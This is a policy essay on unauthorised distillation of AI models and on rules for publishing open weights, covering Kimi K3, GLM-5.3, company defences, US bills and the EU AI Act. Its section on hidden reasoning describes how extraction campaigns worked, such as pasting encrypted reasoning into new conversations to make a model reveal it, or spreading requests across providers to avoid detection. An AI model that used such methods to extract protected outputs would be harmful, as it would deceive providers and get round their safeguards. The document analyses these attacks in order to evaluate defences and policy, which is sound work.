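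A restriction could keep a dangerous model away from many criminals if China also enforced it before anyone published the weights. But it would work just as well if the developer had not used distillation. The case for it would rest on what the model can do, as in the restriction argument, and distillation would add very little. Some of Fedasiuk's other worries about Chinese models, such as hidden tampering with the weights and Chinese servers collecting users' data, would also apply to models made without distillation.

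### Four models and three concerns

People who object to distilled open-weight models may worry about lost investment, military rivalry or misuse by the public. The table gives one example model for each combination of distilled or not and open or closed. "Distilled" here means distilled without permission.

| | Weights published | Weights kept private |
|---|---|---|
| **Distilled** | Kimi K3, if the White House is right: all three concerns | A Grok model trained partly on OpenAI's answers: lost investment |
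| **Not distilled** | A university's hacking model, trained from scratch: public misuse | A model trained in secret for an army: military rivalry |

K3 attracts so much attention because all three concerns apply to it, but they call for different remedies. The remedy for Anthropic's lost investment is sanctions or a lawsuit over the false accounts. Limits on chip sales could slow Moonshot's next model, and tests before release could have shown whether K3 was dangerous enough to hold back. When British and American officials did test it, they found it well behind the best closed models at hacking. On that evidence, the copying charge was a stronger complaint against K3 than the danger of its weights.

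The Grok example is partly hypothetical, because Musk's admission about xAI named no particular model. OpenAI's remedies would be to sue or to block accounts. A ban on open weights would not help OpenAI, since xAI could keep the model behind an API. Customers could still misuse it, but xAI could filter their requests and close their accounts.

The university in the third case trained its model on text it paid for and took nothing from a competitor, so measures against distillation would not affect it. If the model can break into hospital computer systems, the only remedy is a test before release, backed by the power to delay or stop publication. Foreign armies could also download the model, as could the countries they might attack.

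The secret military model is an example from Amodei, who thinks the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its armed forces, for drones, and to its security ministry, for surveillance. A ban on open weights would not affect this model, because China would not publish it. Amodei's main remedy is to stop sales and smuggling of advanced chips. If the developer had also collected American models' answers to train it, the model would belong in the "distilled" row, and blocking that collection could also slow the project.

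Existing military uses of open-weight models don't show that openness is the problem. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the army could presumably have obtained the model without a public release.

Public misuse depends mostly on whether a model's weights are public, while lost investment depends mostly on whether someone copied the model. Military rivalry depends much less on either factor.

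### Where the two problems meet

Lambert argues that Washington is conflating two very different problems. The first is the copying of closed models, which he would leave to the companies for now. The second is what to do when an open-weight model reaches the level of Claude Mythos, which he considers a far more real problem. He thinks people are tempted to apply a solution proposed for the first to the second. The four cases support him, since no single remedy addresses all of them.

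But the two problems overlap in one respect, because keeping a dangerous model closed protects the public only while nobody can copy its abilities from its outputs. If a competitor collects enough answers to reproduce the model's hacking skill and then publishes the resulting model's weights, people can use that skill without going through the original developer's filters and monitoring.

Suppose a laboratory gives selected defenders access to a new model for $d$ months before selling it to everyone. Independent developers would need $t_{\text{own}}$ months to publish an equally dangerous model without copying. Someone who copied the new model's answers could do it $t_{\text{copy}}$ months after general sales began. If nobody outside the selected group gets access early, the protection lasts

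$$T = \min(t_{\text{own}},\; d + t_{\text{copy}}).$$

In an invented example, competitors need nine months to match a model independently, or four months to copy it once they have access. If the developer sells the model to everyone at once, it has four months of protection. If it restricts access for the first three months, it has seven. Restricting access for six months gives it nine months rather than ten, because independent developers have caught up by then, and a longer restriction adds no protection.

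Staged access, in which a few trusted users get a model first, therefore makes distillers wait for the model's answers, in addition to giving defenders a head start. The benefit shrinks if outsiders get access during the restricted period, and Lambert notes that a group on Discord got into Mythos while Anthropic was still limiting it to a private test.

The protection can continue after general release if the public version withholds dangerous answers. Filters on hacking requests would stop direct misuse and also deprive distillers of training examples. They can't fully prevent copying, because a student model that improves at ordinary programming may also improve at attacks. If filters doubled the copying time in the example to eight months, they would add four months, a longer delay than three months of restricted access would provide.

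Lambert's own advice implies the same connection. He writes that if a model has a truly dangerous ability, the only coherent course is not to offer it through an API that people can query directly. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos Preview. The risk of copying is a good reason to protect a closed model's outputs, but it doesn't justify restricting the weights of every developer accused of copying. It also weakens the safety case for closed release, because a company that can't stop competitors from copying its model can't promise that keeping the weights private will contain the danger for long.

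### An open model as a teacher

Publishing a strong model's weights lets anyone distil it more fully than a closed model, and without false accounts. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that distillation has an advantage over reinforcement learning because the teacher, the model being distilled, can give feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one number for a whole attempt. Alibaba's researchers reported that training small Qwen3 models by distillation took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

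CNAS worries that once one Chinese company has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that company's models. This is the best support for D3, because keeping the first copy closed would make further copies harder to produce. But a strong open-weight model would spread its abilities in the same way even if its developer had trained it without copying anyone.

The greater danger to the public may come from smaller models distilled from large ones. K3 needs more chips than most criminals could easily afford, but if someone could distil the hacking skill of a model that size into one that runs on a single server, far more people could use it. Testing before release should therefore cover what a small model could learn from the large one, as well as what the large one can do.

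An open-weight teacher can also reduce the demand for answers stolen from closed models. Lambert wants an American company to publish a model as capable as the best Chinese ones, mainly to change the political argument, but other developers could also lawfully distill it. Companies that want the newest abilities would probably still take answers from closed models. Open teachers can also help make other models safer. Shang and colleagues could transfer their teacher's resistance to harmful requests because the teacher's developers had published its weights.

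## Measures against distillation and their costs

Companies that sell closed models try to make distillation harder in several ways. They show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning trace. They train classifiers to recognise requests that try to extract the full trace and answers that reveal it. They link accounts that behave alike so they can ban a whole network at once. They also check who is signing up and warn one another about suspicious activity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

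Sharing information helps because distillers spread their requests across providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes companies that work through several providers, cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection at any single point. When a provider blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also check the quality of the answers for signs that a provider has started to interfere with them.

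### How a hidden trace can leak

A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning when the customer sends the next message. Providers can send that reasoning to the customer's software in an encrypted form that the customer can't read. The software sends it back with the next request, and the model can then read it. In the campaign that OpenAI reported in September, people copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. The Tribune reports that OpenAI found related prompts across more than 15,000 users and had stopped all of them by 28 July.

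OpenAI now ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read a newer model's reasoning. OpenAI also checks what its models send to outside tools, because a model could reveal its reasoning there without putting it in the answer.

Anthropic has made similar changes. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, API accounts opened since 31 August can't alter certain parts of an earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace.

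### How well the defences work

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measured | Reasoning that distillers extracted from its service | Success of automated attacks in an internal test |
| Result | 90–99% less | From 54.0% to 0.2% for reasoning from an earlier request; from 22.9% to 0.9% for the current request |
| Honest requests blocked by mistake | Under 0.1% | Not published |

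Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls its result "early evidence". The company counted reasoning tokens on its own platform, so the count can't include extraction the company failed to notice or requests distillers moved to another provider. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic concedes it doesn't know how long the protections will withstand new techniques.

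OpenAI ran a controlled test instead. Six attacker models tried to obtain the reasoning, changing their approach according to the replies. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that the attackers saw only what an outside user could see. Their success rate was 54% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

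The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is a 270-fold improvement, but an attacker would now switch to the method that still works 0.9% of the time. If each success yields one trace, collecting 100,000 traces would have taken about

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.54} \approx 185{,}000 \text{ attempts before and } \frac{100{,}000}{0.009} \approx 11 \text{ million after},$$

which is 60 times as many. Eleven million attempts is not an impossible number, since Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba over three months. But 11 million attempts to extract hidden reasoning would be much easier to notice than the same number of programming questions, and OpenAI already acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

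Both results concern reasoning traces, and distillers can still train on ordinary answers. In OpenAI's own distillation experiment, the student model trained on exact traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench at the largest computing budget, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On another security test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%. The student trained on summaries therefore reached 73% and 80% of the other's scores. Cutting the supply of traces by 99% would reduce what a competitor learns by far less than 99%.

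### What honest users pay

Even when a filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, many of the requests it blocks can be honest. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts. A filter that catches 99% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the honest requests would block 990 attempts and 999 honest requests, so about half of the blocked requests would be honest. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. Honest customers may therefore be charged for requests blocked by mistake.

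Developers have also had to change their software. Many programs shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming tool output. With OpenAI's new models, either edit makes the system discard the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to regenerate that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening conversations.

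New rules that OpenAI put into force on 20 November forbid anyone to use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even on behalf of someone else. Companies need OpenAI's approval to resell direct access to the models, but not to build them into their own apps. Stricter checks like these deter distillers, but they also slow down legitimate customers. Toner described this to the Senate as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

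Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives outside researchers of material. Someone studying why a model gave dangerous medical advice would need its full reasoning, because a summary may omit the step where it went wrong. Independent security researchers found some of the weaknesses that OpenAI has since fixed, but the new rules explicitly forbid attempts to extract hidden reasoning, so researchers would presumably need permission to repeat that work. Accusations of copying also become harder to check, since the researchers who compared Kimi K3's reasoning with that of closed models needed samples of the reasoning.

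Anthropic bears some of the cost itself. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### Why better defences may not be enough

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026), published in September, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they greatly raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting models. It suggests that governments may need broader policy tools. A simple model shows why. Suppose a company saves $S$ by distilling, pays $c$ to collect the answers, and faces a probability $p$ of a penalty $F$. Distilling is worthwhile if

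$$c + pF < S.$$

Suppose the company saves $50 million and collecting the answers costs $1 million. If better defences raise the cost tenfold, to $10 million, the company still gains $40 million. If they raise it a hundredfold, to $100 million, the company would stop. Anthropic's reported reduction of 10 to 100 times includes both cases, if the cost of each trace rose in proportion. After a tenfold increase, a one in four chance of losing $200 million would also make the company stop, because it would raise the expected cost from $10 million to $60 million.

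These numbers are invented to illustrate what a defender has to estimate. The relevant cost is also that of distilling from the cheapest good teacher, since distillers can go to a competitor with poor defences even if Anthropic's are excellent. Demand is also broad. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into ordinary industry.

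Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic, telling reporters in July that the problem had a technical solution, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). OpenAI's November results support him on hidden reasoning. But a provider has to give its customers useful answers, and Fedasiuk points out that anyone with those answers can rearrange them into training data. In November, OpenAI itself backed legislation to let the US government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract its models' capabilities.

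### Government measures and China's response

The Trump administration announced a crackdown in April in a White House memo, which Associated Press covered in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (SUN MEDIA, 2026), the memo treats foreign extraction as a threat to national security and existing hacking and trade-secret law as inadequate against it. Fedasiuk thinks the government already has the legal tools it needs, and Just Security recommends using established powers in stages.

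| Measure | What it would do or does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Declares foreign extraction a security threat | Policy statement without penalties of its own |
| H.R. 8283, April | Creates a public list of foreign distillers and allows sanctions | Through committee, not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act, October | Has the US standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary guidance | Before a House committee |
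| Sanctions and blacklisting | Would cut off American goods or freeze assets | Threatened in July |
| Federal DeepSeek ban | Removes DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems | Public since October, justified mainly by data security |

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it and approved it by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by January, when the new Congress meets and Democrats take control of both chambers. Since no committee member opposed it, somebody may well reintroduce it.

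The October bill is much milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have 180 days to start working with companies but no deadline for finishing the guidance. One sponsor made an economic case for the bill, telling Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

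In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. When Reuters asked about distillation in November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements like Bessent's. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in October over stolen AI secrets, but that case concerned a former Google engineer, not distillation. In November, two House committee chairmen urged a wider ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure and listed distillation among their complaints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

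Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitment. After the DeepSeek ban became public, China's commerce ministry promised to "take all necessary measures", as KSAT's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports. The ministry didn't say what those would be. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) adds that the ministry separately opposed the sanctions and asked Washington to use the two countries' dialogue on AI.

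### Whom the main bill would reach

U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) calls the offence a "model extraction attack". As introduced, the bill defines this as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". One of three further conditions must also hold:

- The person gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions.
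- The person uses false or unauthorised credentials.
- The person breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train or improve another model.

The third condition requires no deception, although Hansen describes distillation as something that companies do through false accounts. A customer who signs up honestly and pays the full price still meets the condition by training a model in violation of the provider's terms. The bill excludes training that the provider allows in its terms or by express permission.

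The State Department would publish a list of offenders. The Commerce Department and other agencies would decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, and the president could freeze offenders' American assets. These measures apply only to foreign people and companies, including those outside China and Russia, because the bill counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern".

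| Case | Could the bill's penalties apply? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company collects answers through false accounts | Yes |
| A start-up in Berlin pays under its own name but trains a competing model against the terms | Yes |
| A university in Delhi trains a small research model against the terms | Yes, because the bill has no exception for research or small amounts |
| An American company does what the Berlin start-up did | No, because it is not foreign |
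| A foreign researcher measures a model's accuracy and trains nothing | No, though a large test could look suspicious |

The last case is uncertain because officials may infer the purpose of requests from their volume, timing and coordination. A researcher who sends 200,000 similar questions to test a model for bias might produce a pattern much like a distiller's. Officials would probably have little interest in her or the Berlin start-up, but would have the power to act against the start-up.

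The third condition also lets a company change the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own terms. OpenAI's November rules, for example, explicitly cover grading and selecting data for a competing model. If the bill were law, a foreign firm doing this work could become eligible for sanctions without a vote in Congress. The critics cited by SUN MEDIA would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Such a summary would be difficult under the bill as introduced, which bars officials from publishing companies' confidential information without the companies' permission.

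Supporters have a reasonable case that penalties should go beyond banning accounts. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says the bill closes a loophole through which China distils American models to get around limits on chip exports. That is partly right, since distillation can save computing power, but a distiller still needs chips to train and run the student model.

### Fraud, licences or company enforcement

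Fedasiuk proposes punishing fraud rather than distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, and that making models impossible to distil would artificially protect two or three leading laboratories from everyone else. Under his rule, a company that used thousands of false identities would face sanctions, while the Berlin start-up would face at most a civil claim from the provider. He accepts that sanctions can't recall weights that are already public. They would be meant to punish the company and deter the next campaign, once an independent body had confirmed what happened.

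Sequoia proposes adding a legal way to buy what distillers now take. Leading American companies could sell training rights to verified companies in the United States and allied countries. The sellers could limit these rights to particular skills or to models behind the frontier, charge by use, audit the buyers and withhold the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities. Sequoia invests in start-ups, which would be natural customers for such licences.

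A voluntary market in distillation licences would work only when a buyer saved more than the seller expected to lose. If a licence saved a start-up $20 million but the resulting competitor cost the provider $50 million in profit, no price would satisfy both. OpenAI once let customers distil its models into its own smaller ones, but it is now closing that service. Sequoia anticipates this problem and suggests that the government could eventually make licensed access a condition of major contracts. That would give smaller American developers models they could lawfully distil, but it would not reduce demand from the Chinese companies it excludes. It could also help those companies, because Sequoia would allow buyers to publish the resulting models, which anyone could then distil without false accounts. Keeping licensed access well behind the frontier would limit how much they gained.

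Lambert would leave enforcement to the laboratories, at least for now, because he sees no good government remedy given the available information. His approach avoids sanctions based on disputed evidence and protects small developers from a law that treats them like large fraudsters. But a provider can only ban accounts, and a banned distiller can open new ones. If RAND is right about the incentive, some would keep doing so. A rule against fraud would address this problem with less risk to honest customers than the House bill.

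### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers rules towards its own interests instead of the public's. Lambert accused Anthropic of this on 12 July. He argued that every remedy under discussion would greatly benefit the companies asking for it, and that Anthropic had offered very little technical evidence with its policy demands. Banning the accused Chinese developers would make Anthropic's products much safer from competition, but it would also harm American companies that build on open models, because their products depend on those models continuing to improve.

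Anthropic's best reply is that it has asked for less than Lambert says, since it accepts distillation in general and opposes a ban on open weights. It has also spent money on its defences and given up revenue for them. This is good evidence that it takes the problem seriously, though a company protecting its market would do the same.

Sanctions could still have some of the effect Lambert fears. If the government froze Moonshot's assets, an American hosting company might stop offering Kimi models even if the order did not clearly forbid using weights it had already downloaded. Lambert's complaint about Anthropic's API security has also looked stronger since October, when Anthropic's results suggested that it could do much more than it had.

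The charge applies most strongly to the part of H.R. 8283 that makes breaching a company's terms grounds for federal sanctions. Protecting Anthropic from fraud doesn't require giving it, or any other provider, that much influence over who may compete. The campaigns Anthropic described in February all used fraudulent accounts, which the bill's second condition already covers. Congress could therefore drop the third condition, and the word "contractual" from the first, and still punish those campaigns.

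## Rules for releasing weights

P4 is the claim that a restriction would keep dangerous weights from the people who would misuse them. Whether that is true depends on the kind of restriction and where the developer is based. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro all came from Chinese companies, so a rule that bound only American developers would not have kept any of them off the internet.

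| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Who decides | If a developer abroad publishes similar weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Its own tests | The developer | The delay achieves little |
| Voluntary US testing | Nobody | A classified hacking benchmark | The director of the NSA | No effect |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering a model in the EU | Systemic risk | The European Commission | It applies if the developer serves the EU |
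| Mandatory testing | Developers of the most capable models | A test result, or the developer's size | A regulator or judge | It works only if the other country tests too |
| Access by hazard level | Developers and verified users | The model's hazard level | A regulator | Everyone can get the restricted skill |
| Ban on Chinese models | American agencies or businesses | The developer's nationality | Congress or an agency | Criminals can still download them |
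| General ban | Every developer in the country | A threshold in law | Congress | Copies arrive from abroad |

### Staged release

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of a developer restricting itself. During the two-week delay, selected security partners worked with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Other customers could use it through Z.ai's service, which the company could monitor. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

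Z.ai announced how long it would delay the release before it had finished testing, so the tests seem to have been meant more to prepare for the release than to decide whether it should happen. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. That requirement has no end date. Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

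A licence would not have helped much. Z.ai had not announced one for GLM-5.3 at launch, but it published GLM-5.2 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how the models are used. Stricter terms might have given Z.ai grounds to sue a company that broke them, but they would not have deterred an extortion gang.

For P4, staged release works only while it lasts and nobody else publishes an equivalent model. It also relies on the developer's goodwill. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

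### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In May he had rejected a draft that would have required companies to submit their models for review 90 days before release. Under the signed order, submission is voluntary and takes place up to 30 days before release, as The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking skill. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST, the US standards agency.

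The order also says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models, according to The National Law Review. Officials therefore can't use it to stop someone from publishing weights.

The programme narrowed further on 4 August, when White House officials told leading American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to the tests, according to people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten days later. The exemption may have had a practical reason, since Moonshot was very unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. But it leaves out the models that most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

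The exemption doesn't prevent officials from testing open-weight models in other ways. British and American agencies published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot released the weights, but they had no power to delay the release.

The administration had not published its testing framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and said outsiders could not establish which models it covers. The August exemption may therefore have changed. A September accord between Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia relies mostly on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AP names no Chinese developer among the signatories.

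### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't forbid publishing weights. Its exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, including its test results. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

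Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. For example, a developer can't report incidents involving copies it never sees. The Act's voluntary code of practice acknowledges this problem and, according to Özcan and colleagues, encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that will build on the model.

The Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, which gives the Commission some influence over Z.ai or Moonshot if they want European customers. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes another difference from the American order: the EU's criteria are public. A developer can work out in advance whether they apply.

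China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues describe them as focusing mostly on controlling content, protecting intellectual property and safeguarding users' rights, and much less on testing for dangerous abilities. A model could therefore satisfy such rules and still be very good at breaking into browsers.

### Mandatory testing

Dario Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Anthropic's July statement says that less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be entirely exempt. Amodei argues that legislators should not assume open weights add risk or that they don't, and that testing should settle the question.

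The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress seems narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the company's underlying framework would bind only developers that build very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would not cover a small company with a very dangerous model. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent, foreseeable danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring over 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order to block a model.

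A standard of "imminent" harm is awkward for open weights because the harm may come months after release, when someone has removed the model's refusals and trained it further. By then a judge can do nothing about it. The standard would have to cover harm that becomes unavoidable at release, even if it happens later.

Congress is considering several other proposals, none of which is law.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
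|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) clearly covers open weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available for use, modification or copying, and lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had sold access to a model through an API for six months would therefore have to publish a new report on the model's risks before or when it released the weights, but it wouldn't need permission to release them.

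The text also partly addresses the worry about many small releases. A developer can disregard information that people could already find, but only if they could find it outside a foundation model, so a competitor's dangerous open-weight model would not be an excuse. However, another clause counts only help with weapons that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available.

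The Commerce Secretary could suspend a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). An order could end a danger already under way from a closed model, but for open weights it would have to come before publication, and the developer could publish on the 91st day of a final order if the Secretary didn't renew it.

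Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version may treat weights differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, as she summarized it in November, would let states keep stricter laws.

The other two bills are stricter, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. Publishing weights would presumably count as a release, so the regulator would have to decide before the weights are published, while denying approval could still work. Under SAFE, a model would have to meet government safety standards, which could be harder for an open-weight model if evaluators assumed that users would remove its refusals. Most of SAFE wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and on recent trends, open-weight models would by then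 match closed models that don't exist today.

All three would be hard to enforce against a developer abroad. FRONTIER applies to companies operating in American "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include Z.ai if it sells access to American customers. Officials could threaten its American revenue, but they can't station an evaluator in its Beijing office without China's consent.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested a different regulator, modelled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. It would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' safety worries are genuine but that cheaper models threaten their business. Companies that sell closed models should therefore have no vote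 on whether a competitor may release a model's weights.

### Access by hazard level

A government could set conditions that become stricter as models become more dangerous, rather than only allowing or forbidding their release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a 2026 proposal, would sort models into hazard levels, as American agencies already do with nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Under the proposal, the standards agency, the national laboratories, and the security and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each within six months.

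Özcan and colleagues apply a similar idea to open weights. Developers could publish most models freely, but the most capable ones would face further conditions, and some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. A hospital network could then run a powerful model on its own machines, which it couldn't do if the model had to stay fully closed.

Tiered access is risky because every verified user has a complete copy of the weights, which could leak. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. With 20 holders, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. With 200 holders, it is about 87%. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but it leaked. Tiered access therefore suits a small group with good security much better than every business that might want the model.

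### Bans

Bans on Chinese models in American government offices or businesses may protect data, but they do little for P4, because criminals won't obey them.

A rule aimed at developers would come closer to P4. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the Department of Energy to test any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to hand over weights, code and training data on request and could not deploy a model without complying. The bill counts open-source release as deployment, so it would place a strict condition on publishing weights, but a developer that cooperated could still publish them.

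The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention open weights, but it could amount to a ban on releasing them. It would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which no company can do once thousands of strangers have copied a model. But the bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so a developer that published the weights on the first day would apparently fall outside the bill. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a model already earning that much might not be able to.

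Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go furthest. They propose a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban would also apply to closed models, and probably wouldn't affect any open-weight model available today.

### Copies from abroad

The main objection to all these rules is that if the United States stops an American company from publishing a model, a Chinese company may publish an equally capable one. Attackers would then get the same capabilities, and American developers would lose users. The objection is very strong against a rule that applies in only one country, and strongest for hacking, where the best open-weight models already come from other countries.

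One reply is that delay has value even if it is temporary. In the earlier example of the gangs, a release with a marginal risk of $45 million a year also brought benefits of $40 million. If an equal foreign model appeared four months later, blocking the release would have prevented

$$\$45 \text{ million} \times \tfrac{4}{12} = \$15 \text{ million}$$

of harm, at the cost of about $13 million in lost benefits. Leakage shrinks both numbers in the same proportion, so it doesn't by itself turn a worthwhile restriction into a bad one. However, some costs don't shrink, such as the expense of enforcement and the customers who move to the foreign model and stay there. On the other side, a flaw that defenders fix during those four months stays fixed. Delay is therefore worth most when defenders have a plan for using it.

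Another reply is that governments can regulate the companies that make weights easy to use. Hugging Face is an American company, and Congress could require it to remove a model. Cloud companies could refuse to host the model, which would be an obstacle for someone who wanted to run Kimi K3, since Moonshot recommends 64 chips for it. GLM-5.3 needs only about eight, which a gang could rent under a false name, and the cloud company might not know what was running on them. Foreign sites and file-sharing networks would still carry the weights. Rules for hosts would probably stop casual misuse and inconvenience everyone else, including the security teams that now download these models legally.

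Limits on chip sales to China, Amodei's preferred remedy, would also hinder developers beyond the reach of American law. They would probably slow a company's work on its next large model but do less to stop it from improving an existing one, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2.

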